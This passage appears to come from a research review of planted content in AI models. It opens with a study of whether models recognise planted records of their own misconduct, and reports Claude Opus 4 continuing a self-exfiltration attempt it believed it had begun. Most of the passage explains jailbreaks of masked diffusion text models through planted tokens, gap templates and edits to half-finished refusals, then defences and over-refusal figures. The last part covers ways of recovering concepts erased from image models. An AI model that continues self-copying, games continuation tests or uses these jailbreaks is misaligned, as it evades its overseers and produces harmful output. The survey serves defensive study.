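Wang and colleagues also tested harmless records, for which genuine examples exist for comparison, and the results depended heavily on the setting. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on programming tasks and 52% on everyday chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% and 74%. With another wording, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy on programming tasks dropped to 52%.

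Some of the clues had nothing to do with authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini claimed one successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said, "I remember the whole thinking process." In other records, the testing software had attached tags to GPT-5.2's messages. The researchers' viewer didn't show these tags, but the tested models received them, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence. The tags shifted Opus 4.5's answers by 24 percentage points on the chats and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on the programming tasks, though the second shift amounts to only four of 47 answers.

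To pass a continuation test reliably by recognising planted records, a badly behaved model would have to distinguish them from records of its own misconduct and rarely mistake either for the other. Results from the harmless records suggest that the models tested couldn't do this. But even unreliable recognition can distort a score, because a model looks better behaved than it is each time it abandons a record only because the record seems to be someone else's.

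A model may also be more likely to continue earlier text if it believes it wrote that text. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, in which the model generally continued an attempt to copy itself outside the company once it believed it had begun one. Anthropic described this as excessive deference to a user, who in this case was an earlier instance of the model. Such a model could abandon a planted record that it did not believe it had written, yet continue misconduct it had started itself.

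## Planted tokens in text models that fill in masks

In the experiments described so far, the planted text came before the text the model wrote. In a masked diffusion language model, planted text can appear anywhere in the reply, so any refusal has to fit around it.

Most of the research uses a few small open-weight models, mainly LLaDA (8 billion parameters), LLaDA 1.5, which had further training on preferences, and Dream (7 billion parameters), which started from the weights of an autoregressive model. Companies also sell text diffusion models, such as Mercury 2 from Inception Labs, but the measurements below come from the open models.

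### How the blanks fill up

At each step the network reads the request and the whole row of words and blanks, then predicts a token for every blank at once. The *sampler*, the software that decides what to do with these predictions, keeps the few that the network is most confident about and turns the rest back into blanks. The network then runs again with the new words as context. Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, give a rule for position $i$ at step $n$ that amounts to this:

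$$
y_i^{(n)} =
\begin{cases}
\hat{y}_i^{(n)} & \text{if } i \text{ was blank and its prediction is among the } k \text{ most confident} \\
\text{blank} & \text{if } i \text{ was blank and its prediction is not among them} \\
y_i^{(n-1)} & \text{if } i \text{ already held a word}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $\hat{y}_i^{(n)}$ is the new prediction and $k$ is the number of words the sampler fixes at each step. Some samplers choose positions at random instead of by confidence. Many also divide a long reply into blocks and finish one block before starting the next.

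Suppose the film club's chatbot works this way, and a user asks how the film ends. The reply has room for six words, and the sampler fixes up to two per step. The table shows the reply first with nothing planted, then with "detective" planted as the third word.

| Step | Nothing planted | "Detective" planted |
|---|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ | □ □ detective □ □ □ |
| 1 | Sorry □ can't □ □ □ | The □ detective stole □ □ |
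| 2 | Sorry I can't □ □ ending | The □ detective stole the painting |
| 3 | Sorry I can't reveal the ending | The old detective stole the painting |

"Sorry, I" doesn't fit before the planted word "detective", so the word before it has to be something like "the" or "old". The word after it is probably a verb. One planted word has changed the text on both sides, including the opening.

The model can still refuse, for example with "Sorry, the detective stays a secret", which also has six words and reveals nothing. But it has to find a refusal that fits, and each additional planted word leaves fewer of them. If "stole" and "painting" were fixed as well, hardly any would be left.

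### Why planted words stay in place

The network could in principle identify "detective" as out of place. It reads the row in both directions, so it could use words added later to reevaluate an earlier one. But the sampler can't replace the word, because the last line of its rule leaves filled positions unchanged.

Training doesn't prepare the network to object either. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, describe the usual method, which hides a random share $\lambda$ of the tokens in a real text $x$ and asks the network to restore them:

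$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i \,\text{hidden}} \log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right]$$

The training loss covers only the hidden positions, and the visible tokens always come from the original text. The network is therefore trained to predict words that fit the visible tokens, but not to detect errors in those tokens.

Refusals also persist because tokens stay fixed once the model has filled them in. *Re-Mask and Redirect* (Singh, 2026) found that LLaDA had fixed an average of 8.5 refusal tokens a quarter of the way through the process, while Dream had fixed 3.1. After that, the refusal is as hard to remove as planted text would be. This resembles shallow alignment, except that safety training mainly affects the early steps, wherever in the reply the tokens from those steps appear. Jeung and colleagues compared LLaDA with its base model on 150 harmful requests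 and found a large difference in the first few steps that soon shrank. The pattern was the same whether the sampler filled in tokens from left to right, by confidence or at random.

Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, measured how much planted text it takes to make LLaDA answer harmful requests. They used the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. At a chosen step, they replaced LLaDA's predictions with a harmful reply from another model, kept only as many of the reply's tokens as the sampler would normally have fixed by then, and let LLaDA finish. A single planted token raised the attack success rate from 2% to 21%, or to 17.3% when they averaged three runs. With about 16 of the 128 tokens planted, the rate reached 88.7%.

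An attacker who can edit only the request can exploit the same weakness. Yamabe and Sakuma used an automated search to find text that, when added to the request, made a harmful reply more likely at the first step alone. This succeeded on 58.0% of requests to LLaDA. A search that tried to estimate the likelihood over the whole process succeeded on 20.0% and took about 20 times as long. Once the first harmful tokens are in place, the sampler keeps them, even though nobody planted them.

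### Templates with gaps

*The Devil behind the mask* introduced the *DIJA* attack in July 2025. The attack gives the model an undisguised harmful request, followed by a partly written reply with gaps, which the model fills to match the surrounding text. People also use this format for legitimate purposes, such as replacing one weak sentence in a letter or extracting information from a document into a form with fixed headings.

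DIJA succeeded on up to 100% of requests on Dream, as measured by a keyword count. This measure is weak for this attack because a template can leave little room for the usual refusal phrases, even if the model fills it with something harmless. Later studies with stricter judges still found high success rates (see the discussion of defences).

*The Devil behind the mask* attributes DIJA's success both to the fixed text around each gap and to the model filling many gaps in parallel, which leaves it little opportunity to stop. The fixed text is probably more important. When Jeung and colleagues made the sampler fill LLaDA's gaps from left to right, DIJA still succeeded on 81.3% of requests, compared with 83.1% when the sampler filled them in order of confidence. On Dream, DIJA succeeded slightly more often with left-to-right filling. If the attack depended mainly on the unusual order of generation,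 a conventional order should have reduced its success more.

In October 2026, Gan, Cheng and colleagues showed in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* that an attacker doesn't need to design a template. They took harmful replies, hid a share of the tokens and had LLaDA restore them. The attack success rate was 97.75% with 30% of the tokens hidden and 85.5% with 90% hidden. The lower figure is more informative, because when only 30% of a harmful reply is missing, the attacker has supplied most of what the judge reads.

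Their full method also hides any openly harmful words still visible. It succeeded on 76.0% of requests to LLaDA from HarmBench, another standard collection, compared with 60.0% for DIJA. The original replies came from using a conventional jailbreak on an autoregressive model. When they applied that jailbreak directly to LLaDA, it worked on only 11.5% of requests. A model can therefore resist a jailbreak prompt and still rebuild the answer that the prompt obtained from another model.

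The practical gain is less clear, because the attacker must already have a harmful answer from another model. The method would matter more if the diffusion model added knowledge that the first model lacked, and a high ASR doesn't show that it does. *MaskForge* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. Its attack uses other language models to invent templates and reuse the structures that work. When those fail, a model without safety training drafts a harmful answer, and the attack blanks out the harmful parts to make a new template. The attack's ASR averaged 79.3% across five models and three sets of requests.

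### Changing a half-finished reply

Templates are in place before generation begins, but Singh intervened after the model had started to refuse. He cleared the early part of the reply, which held most of the refusal, and planted an opening in which the model agrees to help. On 159 HarmBench requests to LLaDA, clearing the refusal alone gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.4%, and planting the opening alone gave 5.7%. Doing both gave 76.1%.

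When Singh cleared the refusal without planting an opening, LLaDA wrote nearly the same refusal again, and 3.2% of the tokens differed from an undisturbed run. The request was still harmful, and nothing in the reply favored answering it. When Singh planted the opening without clearing the refusal, the opening replaced the start of the refusal but later refusal words remained, and the model completed the text to match them. When Singh did both, no refusal words remained to contradict the opening. The model's average confidence in its predictions was 92%, compared with 62% after clearing alone.

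In the spoiler example, planting "Sure" at the start of a half-finished refusal might give "Sure □ can't □ □ ending". The easiest way to complete that sentence still doesn't reveal the ending. If someone also masks "can't" and "ending", a spoiler fits naturally after "Sure".

Other experiments support this account. Jeung and colleagues planted openings in LLaDA before it had written anything, and these succeeded on 69.6% of HarmBench requests, compared with 5.7% in Singh's test. The openings and judges were not the same, but the gap is large, and the obvious difference is that LLaDA had not yet written a refusal. The account also explains why Singh's result differs from that of Lyu and colleagues, who found that autoregressive models usually continued harmful words planted after a refusal. In Singh's test, the surviving refusal words came after the planted opening, so the model had to write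 text that led into them.

The effect of reply length is harder to interpret. On a set of 50 requests, the success rate of Singh's attack on LLaDA fell from 94% with room for 64 tokens to 52% with room for 512. Singh attributes this to the planted opening losing influence in a longer reply. But the model clearly refused in only 14% of the longest replies, so much of the drop came from less harmful answers rather than overrides.

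Singh's attack requires white-box access, meaning the attacker can read and alter the reply while the model is generating it. Anyone running LLaDA or Dream on their own machine has this access, but they could also plant text before generation or retrain the model. Singh argues that commercial services may be exposed too, because Mercury 2 can stream its intermediate states to customers. However, seeing those states doesn't mean customers can change them, and Singh didn't test Mercury.

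The April preprint overstated the case when it said that safety in these models rests on a single assumption, that fixed tokens are permanent. DIJA changes no fixed tokens and still works. The later conference abstract by Singh says more cautiously that safety "relies heavily" on this assumption.

### Training models to recover

Yamabe and Sakuma's defence is to train the model on the situation that ordinary safety training leaves out. In *recovery alignment*, training begins from a harmful reply $\tilde{y}$ with most of its tokens blanked out. The model fills in the rest, and a separate reward model $R$ scores the result for safety and usefulness:

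$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y)\big], \qquad y \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, \text{partly blanked } \tilde{y})$$

The planted part grows during training, because a model that starts with the hardest cases rarely produces a good reply to learn from. When Yamabe and Sakuma made the planted part too large, the model learned to earn reward by producing meaningless text.

They also ran the same training from a fully blank reply, which shows how much the planted tokens contribute. These are the success rates on LLaDA.

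| Attack | Original model | Trained from blanks | Recovery alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 planted token | 17.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| About 16 planted tokens | 88.7% | 76.7% | 8.3% |
| About 32 planted tokens | 96.7% | 92.3% | 50.7% |
| DIJA | 92.0% | 82.3% | 35.7% |

Training with planted tokens clearly helps the model reply safely, but it is not enough once too much of the reply is fixed. Yamabe and Sakuma think that with so many harmful words in place, a natural-sounding safe reply may be practically impossible. The training changed ordinary ability little on average. LLaDA's mean score on 11 benchmarks rose from 52.2% to 52.6%, although its score on one programming test fell from 22.0% to 17.1%.

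Safety training that targets a different part of the reply helps much less. In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2026) train models to put refusals in the middle of the reply because they assume attackers have little control over the tokens there. Templates with gaps undermine that assumption. In Yamabe and Sakuma's tests, DIJA still succeeded on 86.7% of requests to LLaDA after this training.

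A2D, the method of Jeung and colleagues, trains the model to put an end-of-text marker in any gap in a harmful passage. Given "The old □ stole the □", the film club's chatbot would learn to put the marker in both gaps. The planted words remain, but the model adds nothing to them. The marker doesn't have to make sense next to the words around it, so the model doesn't need a refusal that fits. In ordinary training, the model already learns to use the marker to fill the unused space after a reply.

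On HarmBench, A2D cut DIJA's success rate from 82.9% to 1.3% on LLaDA and from 84.4% to 0.0% on Dream. A2D did nearly as well when Jeung and colleagues supplied a harmful reply with only one sentence missing. By contrast, recovery alignment had worked poorly when a quarter of the tokens were fixed, though the tests and judges differed. A2D lowered LLaDA's average scores on general knowledge and mathematics by less than one point.

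The evidence on unnecessary refusals is more mixed. The A2D models answered every question in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. On 70 longer prompts of the same sort, LLaDA answered 47.1%, down from 55.7%, while LLaDA 1.5 improved from 45.7% to 54.3%. Both tests use ordinary requests, so neither measures how often a model wrongly leaves holes in a legitimate half-finished text, such as a leaflet about dangerous household chemicals.

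Singh then tried the attack on half-finished replies against a copy of LLaDA trained with A2D's published code. It succeeded on 89.9% of requests, compared with 76.1% on the undefended model. Singh's explanation is that an ordinary refusal extends past the part the attack clears, and the remaining words make the model less likely to continue the planted opening. A model that refuses with end-of-text markers leaves no such words.

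This fits the finding about conflicting context, but it can't be the whole explanation. When an opening is planted before generation starts, there are no leftover refusal words to conflict with it either, yet Jeung and colleagues found that A2D cut the success rate of such openings on LLaDA from 69.6% to 1.9%. If the absence of refusal words were enough to make A2D fail, those openings should have worked too. Perhaps Singh's openings were more effective, or the retrained copy was weaker than the original. Running both attacks on one copy with the same judge would help settle this. For now, Singh's result is good evidence that A2D's protection has a gap, but weaker evidence that silent refusals cause it.

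### Reopening words that the sampler has fixed

The remaining defences leave the trained parameters alone and change how the sampler works. DiffuGuard begins with the choice of which words to fix. If "Sure" narrowly beats "Sorry" in confidence, an ordinary sampler fixes "Sure" and the chance to refuse may be gone. DiffuGuard therefore mixes each prediction's confidence $c_i$ with a random number $R_i$ between 0 and 1, and reduces the randomness over the $N$ steps:

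$$s_i = (1-\alpha_n)\,c_i + \alpha_n R_i, \qquad \alpha_n = \alpha_0\left(1 - \frac{n-1}{N-1}\right)$$

DiffuGuard also checks the first block of the reply. Before generation, it records the network's internal activity on the bare request. A large difference between this and the activity on the full input suggests that a template is distorting the response. In that case, the sampler re-masks some of the words it has filled in and blocks the same words from returning to those positions.

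Across four models and six kinds of attack, DiffuGuard lowered the average ASR from 47.9% to 27.8%, or to 14.7% with an added safety reminder to the model. Against DIJA on LLaDA, the reopening step accounted for the whole benefit. The ASR fell from 98.7% to 51.9% with or without the randomness, but only to 98.1% without the reopening step.

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, reopen much more of the text. They first tracked tokens in LLaDA whose internal activity looked harmful when the sampler fixed them. In successful attacks, 80% of these tokens still looked harmful 32 steps later and 72% after 96 steps, so filling in the surrounding text didn't correct the problem. In their May 2026 defence, a small classifier inspects the first block. If the block looks unsafe, the sampler reopens all of it, along with 80% of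 the tokens in the prompt. The method also steers the network's activity towards refusal while it fills the blanks, more strongly when the reply looks more dangerous.

On LLaDA, this cut the success rate of planted openings from 32.7% to 0.7%, but it cut DIJA's only from 85.5% to 63.4%. When Lee and colleagues left the prompt intact, most of the improvement against DIJA disappeared, and the attack succeeded 82.0% of the time. That makes sense because DIJA's template is part of the prompt, so remasking only the model's own words leaves the template in place to influence their replacements. But masking most of what the user wrote is drastic and may remove details that a legitimate user needs.

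The timing of the check also mattered. On Dream, DIJA succeeded on 59.3% of requests when the check came a quarter of the way through the reply and 76% when it came at the end, according to a single judge. When Lee and colleagues averaged the results from two judges, their defence barely changed DIJA's success rate on Dream, which was 35.8% before and 36.0% after.

They also found that DiffuGuard made Dream less safe, raising DIJA's success rate from 35.8% to 56.7%. Li and colleagues had reported a fall from 99.2% to 6.9% on the same model. The two teams used different requests and judges, and their results for the undefended model already differed widely. Even on HarmBench alone, estimates of DIJA's success rate on undefended Dream range from 46.5% (Lee and colleagues) through 60.5% (Gan and colleagues) to 84.4% (Jeung and colleagues). A defence's reported gain on Dream is therefore weak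 evidence until another team has reproduced it under the same conditions.

Other researchers have built samplers that correct ordinary mistakes by revising words that are already filled in. LLaDA2.1, a later model in the LLaDA family, can replace such a word if it finds a sufficiently likely substitute. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) gives an example where this fails, the sentence "He felt very purple." The model gives "purple" a probability of about 0.00002, low enough to identify it as an error. But the best alternatives, "sad" and "happy", have probabilities of only 0.12 and 0.11, below the 0.5 required for a replacement, so "purple" stays. Turning the word back into a blank avoids this problem because the model can remove it before finding a likely substitute.

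*Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) applies this idea with a simple test, reopening position $i$ whenever the probability of its current word falls below a threshold:

$$p(y_i \mid \text{the current text}) < \tau$$

*BackPlay* (2026) instead estimates how likely each visible word is to be an error. It checks only every few steps, to let more context build up, and limits how many words it masks again each time. Both methods need such limits because a sampler could otherwise keep removing and restoring the same word.

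These samplers come close to the revision that masked models can do in principle, but there is little reason to expect them to stop an attack. They revise words that seem out of place, and a harmful answer can be perfectly coherent. In Singh's experiment, the model was more confident when it complied than when it refused again. A leftover "can't" in an otherwise compliant reply might be the word that looks most like a mistake, and removing it would help the attacker. *Remask, Don't Replace* also exempts the prompt from revision, so a template supplied there would survive.

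A safety check could look for tampering instead of unlikely words. Singh tested two such checks on 50 attacks. The first looked for an increase in the number of blanks and caught only 14% of the attacks, because the planted opening filled many of the positions that the attack had cleared. The second compared the model's earlier predictions for the start of the reply with the words that later appeared there, and it caught all 50 with no false alarms. Someone running an open model could switch the second check off, and it wouldn't catch a template like DIJA's, which is already in place when the model makes its first prediction.

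## Inpainting and half-finished images in diffusion models

An image diffusion model recomputes the whole canvas at every step, so it can override a planted partial image more easily than a masked text model, which usually can't change a word once it is in place, can override planted text. How easily it can do so depends on how the planted content is inserted and how much noise still covers it.

### How a picture emerges from noise

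Training starts with a finished picture $x_0$, which is a long list of pixel values. The training software mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $a_t$ falls from 1 for a clean picture to almost 0 for pure noise. When $a_t$ is 0.04, the picture has a weight of 0.2 and the noise 0.98. The network receives the noisy picture, the step $t$ and usually a description $c$, and learns to predict the noise.

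Generation runs the other way. At each step, the software uses the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$ to estimate the finished picture, then mixes that estimate with slightly less noise than before:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)}{\sqrt{a_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

Suppose a pixel's true value is 0.5, its noise is 1 and $a_t$ is 0.36. The noisy value is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.1$. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, it estimates the true value as $(1.1 - 0.72)/0.6$, or about 0.63, which is 0.13 too high. The same error in predicted noise shifts the estimate more early in the run, when $a_t$ is small, because the formula divides by $\sqrt{a_t}$. At $a_t = 0.04$, the estimate would be off by 0.49. Early estimates are therefore vague, and the network relies heavily on the description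 and any faint structure in the canvas.

Even a very noisy canvas can contain a lot of structure. Again at $a_t = 0.04$, a patch of sky with a brightness of 0.5 contributes 0.1 to each pixel, while the noise typically contributes about 0.98, so a single pixel reveals almost nothing. But the noise is independent between pixels, so averaging over 10,000 of them shrinks it to about 0.01, a tenth of the sky's contribution. Large shapes and areas of colour therefore become detectable long before fine detail does, and the layout of an unfinished picture is the first thing to carry over.

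### Holding pixels fixed and handing over a canvas

In inpainting, a mask $m$ is 1 where the software must preserve the supplied picture and 0 in the hole. One common method adds the right amount of noise to the supplied picture at every step and pastes it over the model's work:

$$x_{t-1} = m \odot x_{t-1}^{\text{supplied}} + (1-m) \odot x_{t-1}^{\text{model}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The software overwrites the model's predictions outside the hole, so they make no difference. The model can override only inside the hole, and its output there has to fit the surroundings, much as a masked text model has to write around planted words.

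Someone supplies a half-finished picture $x_t$ once, and the model can change any part of it in the remaining steps, so it could turn a faint church into a barn. The later $x_t$ is supplied, the larger $a_t$ is and the less the model can change.

### Why concept erasure makes a good test

*Concept erasure* means editing an image model so that it no longer generates a chosen object, person or style. It allows a clean test of planted content because the original model can draw the object and the edited model rarely does when asked. If someone plants part of a church in an image and the edited model finishes it, the model has deferred to the planted content. A classifier can check the result, and the test doesn't require generating anything dangerous.

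The way erasure works also suggests where it might fail. At each step, the software normally obtains one prediction with the description and one without, and exaggerates the difference by a factor $\alpha$:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + \alpha\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big]$$

The bracket is the push that the word "church" gives the picture. A well-known method, erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), trains the edited model to reverse that push. As Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, the edited model's new target is

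$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_\theta(x_t) - \eta\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big]$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. This target covers only predictions that the model makes with "church" in the description. If the outline of a church is already on the canvas, the prediction without a description may still lead towards a church.

Pham and colleagues first tried to bring back erased objects by changing only the prompt. They searched for artificial words, lists of numbers in the form the model uses for real words, that would make it draw the objects again. Across ten objects, a classifier recognised the object in 0.2% of ESD's pictures when the prompt used the ordinary name and in 60.1% when it used the artificial word. The team concluded that erasure worked more like filtering the input than removing the object from the model.

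A search like this could teach the model something new, so the researchers also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of one model's training data. The search worked much worse for the missing digit. Most later studies of planted pictures lack such a control.

### Finishing pictures that another model began

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues planted unfinished pictures in edited copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model from 2022. The edits erased ten objects, including a church, a parachute and a tench (a fish), and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

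The study compared seven concept-erasure methods. ESD-x retrains the layers that connect the description to the picture, and ESD-u retrains the rest of the network. Unified concept editing (UCE) calculates a direct change to the connecting layers, and RECE repeats this kind of change to remove word representations that still produce the concept. STEREO searches for prompts that still produce the concept, then trains the model against them. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on pictures of the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to produce the concept more often, then moves the original model's parameters in the opposite direction.

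In each test, the unedited model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the edited model ran the rest. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts the researchers hadn't erased.

| Model | Prompt alone | After 5 planted steps | After 10 planted steps | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 78.0% | 78.0% | – |
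| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

UCE appeared to erase the object when the model was tested with only a prompt. When the edited model started from an image with a fifth of the denoising steps already done, it completed the object about four fifths as often as the unedited model. Even five steps were enough to undo much of the erasure, though the image was still mostly noise at that point.

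A model's resistance to adversarial prompts was a poor guide to whether it would complete a planted picture. An automated prompt search recovered the object from RECE in 7.2% of cases, compared with 26.8% for UCE, but RECE completed planted pictures nearly as often as UCE after five steps. STEREO never drew the object when prompted with its ordinary name and usually did not complete planted pictures after five steps, but it completed about a fifth of them after ten.

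The edited UCE model must have contributed something of its own to the finished object, beyond what any competent model could have drawn from the planted canvas. The gradient-ascent model received the same kind of canvas and completed the object in at most 3.2% of cases. It was also worse at drawing in general, but that can't explain so low a figure when the classifier still recognised 52.2% of its other concepts. A model trained without any churches would be a better comparison, because it would show how often general skill at drawing buildings is enough to finish a church.

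The percentages cover only the objects. For the styles, the researchers showed examples and used a CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches a phrase. In one example, UCE returned to Van Gogh's style after only five planted steps.

### What the inpainting scores measure

The inpainting results look much worse for erasure at first, with no method appearing to have much effect. Lu and colleagues cut a square from the middle of each picture and had the edited models fill it. The classifier recognised the object in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results, depending on the erasure method, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model.

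But the classifier was given the whole picture. The hole was 225 pixels square in a 512-pixel-square picture, or about 19% of the area, and the other 81% was a real picture of the object. A classifier can recognise a church from its tower and roof whatever fills the middle. Gradient ascent scored 61.7% here, although it almost never produced the object in the other tests, so most of that score must have come from the supplied pixels.

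The CLIP score for the hole alone is more informative. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 26.8 for ESD-x, 26.3 for RECE, 25.9 for the task vector, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. All the edited models therefore filled the hole with something less like the object than the unedited model did, and the methods differed more on this score than on the classifier. The scores varied by about 2 to 3 points from picture to picture, so small differences in these averages mean little. A model can also raise its score without any knowledge of churches, by extending a wall or a patch of colour across the hole.

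The methods also ranked differently on the two tasks. The task-vector model rarely completed half-finished pictures, yet it filled a hole in Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* with recognisable Van Gogh. ESD-u scored low on filling the hole but completed about a third of the half-finished objects. Intact surroundings provide sharp local detail throughout the run, while an early, half-finished image provides a faint layout of the whole. An edit can evidently block one of these cues without blocking the other.

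### Avoiding a concept or removing it

Lu and colleagues explain these differences with two models of erasure. In *avoidance*, the edit changes how the description guides the image, but the model can still draw the concept if something other than the description leads to it. In *removal*, the edit makes the model unlikely to produce the concept from any starting point.

A model that has lost "church" but still responds to the word should produce a closely related subject instead, while a model that steers away from churches could produce almost anything else. As the researchers increased the strength of the edits, gradient ascent and the task vector did tend to produce one consistent substitute, while the two ESD methods produced a wider variety of pictures.

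In another test, the researchers added extra noise after each step, without planting anything, so that the picture could drift back towards the erased concept. They generated 24 versions for each prompt and kept the one with the highest CLIP score. The classifier recognised the object in 30.7% of the kept images for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u and 21.9% for UCE, but in only 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO. Choosing the best of 24 raises all the figures but doesn't explain the gap between methods.

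The categories are still imprecise, since STEREO looks like removal in this test and like partial avoidance after ten planted steps. In the published version of the study, Lu and colleagues also steered the image with a small classifier trained to recognise the concept, and found traces of the concept in models that had resisted other tests. But the classifier adds outside information about the concept, so recovering the concept this way doesn't establish that all the information needed to produce it was still in the edited model.

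The three removal methods that best resisted a half-finished image after five steps were also the three worst at drawing other things. After the researchers erased Van Gogh with gradient ascent or STEREO, the model also became worse at drawing churches and Picassos. An edit meant to affect only Van Gogh could therefore give worse results to someone restoring a photograph of a church. This resembles a false override, but the model fails because it has lost ability, not because it has mistaken a legitimate picture for a forbidden one.

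Some of the damage may be hard to avoid because concepts overlap. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove the related style of Edvard Munch, and there is no obvious answer. If the model uses the same knowledge of thick, swirling brushwork for both, removing it from one will affect the other.

### Choosing the starting noise

An attacker can also plant a picture at the first step by choosing starting noise that leads to an erased concept. This works because, with the deterministic formula above, the same description and starting noise always produce the same result. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) found such noise for a range of erased concepts and generated high-quality images from it.

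The usual way to find it is *inversion*, which starts from a picture of the concept and works backwards. Rearranging the generation formula gives

$$x_t = C_1(t)\,x_{t-1} + C_2(t)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend only on the noise schedule. The unknown $x_t$ appears on both sides, so standard inversion substitutes the network's prediction for $x_{t-1}$, and small errors build up. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, instead adjusted $x_t$ at each step until the two sides nearly matched. They left the description empty, which made an edit to the model's handling of words largely irrelevant.

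On models that had supposedly lost Van Gogh's style, the method succeeded in 70% of cases against ESD and 44% against STEREO, compared with 32% and 4% for the best text-based attack. For the tench, it succeeded in 72% of cases against STEREO, compared with at most 2% for text-based attacks. Xiang and colleagues took this as proof that the visual knowledge was still in the models.

Their own follow-up, *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), undermined that proof. It ran the method on an untrained network with random parameters. The method still "recovered" Van Gogh in 60% of cases, more often than it had from STEREO, because the starting noise already contained the picture and the network only passed it through.

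The improved method checks whether the canvas behaves as it would in a real run. If a picture has $D$ values, the expected sum of their squares after noising is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x_t\|^2 = a_t\|x_0\|^2 + (1-a_t)D$$

On the random network, this sum fell far below the expected level as the inversion went on. The new method penalises this. It also skips the sensitive first tenth of the inversion by adding ordinary random noise to the picture. With both changes, recovery from the random network fell to 0%. Recovery from the edited models stayed high, at 60% against ESD and 46% against STEREO for Van Gogh, and 64% and 66% for the tench.

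That is much better evidence, but it doesn't settle what the models retain. A random network has learned nothing about pictures, whereas an edited model retains what it learned about edges, faces, water and paint. Given sufficiently detailed noise, it might be able to rebuild a fish even if it had never been trained on one. The results often matched the target's composition as well as its subject, which suggests that the noise carried information about that particular picture. A control is still needed, using a model trained on everything except fish, similar to the missing-digit experiment.

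Inversion is also of limited use to an attacker, because it needs a picture of the erased concept and often returns a very similar one. Someone who wants new pictures in a forbidden style would gain more from a half-finished image or an artificial word, if the model responds to it.

### Adding the concept inside the network

Researchers have also tried to restore erased concepts without planting anything in the picture. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split another network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared prompts that differed in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", and looked for features that distinguished the prompts in the original model but responded less after erasure. They then added the original pattern back while the edited model was generating.

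The researchers judged 67 combinations of concept and erasure method suitable for testing. Recovery was common for objects (21 of 23 combinations) and rare for artistic styles (5 of 19). All five style recoveries were for the painter Georges Seurat, whose dots a detector may recognise as a texture. These totals overstate how well the method works because they combine two ways of choosing where to intervene, and because the researchers had reused some of the test scenes while developing it.

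In a fresh test with the method fixed in advance, a detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15%) from a UCE model from which cats had been erased, compared with 76% earlier for the same combination. It found none in 48 pictures when the researchers added random patterns instead. Three people who judged another sample found a recognisable cat in the requested scene more often, in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 for random patterns.

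The added pattern came from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. The test therefore shows that an edited model can still respond to a supplied signal for "cat", but not how much information about cats it contained beforehand. The same uncertainty applies to half-finished pictures, which also come from a model that still has the concept.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, briefly retrained models that had been edited to erase concepts, which often brought the concepts back in convincing detail. This matters for anyone publishing a model's parameters, but it tests how easily someone can reverse the edit, not how an unmodified model responds to a planted picture.

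### Defences for editors and video

The simplest way for a service to protect against noise chosen by an attacker is to generate the noise itself and refuse partly denoised images. An attacker who can't supply $x_t$ can't use inversion or a half-finished run. A chat service does the equivalent when it always begins the assistant's reply itself instead of accepting an opening from the user.

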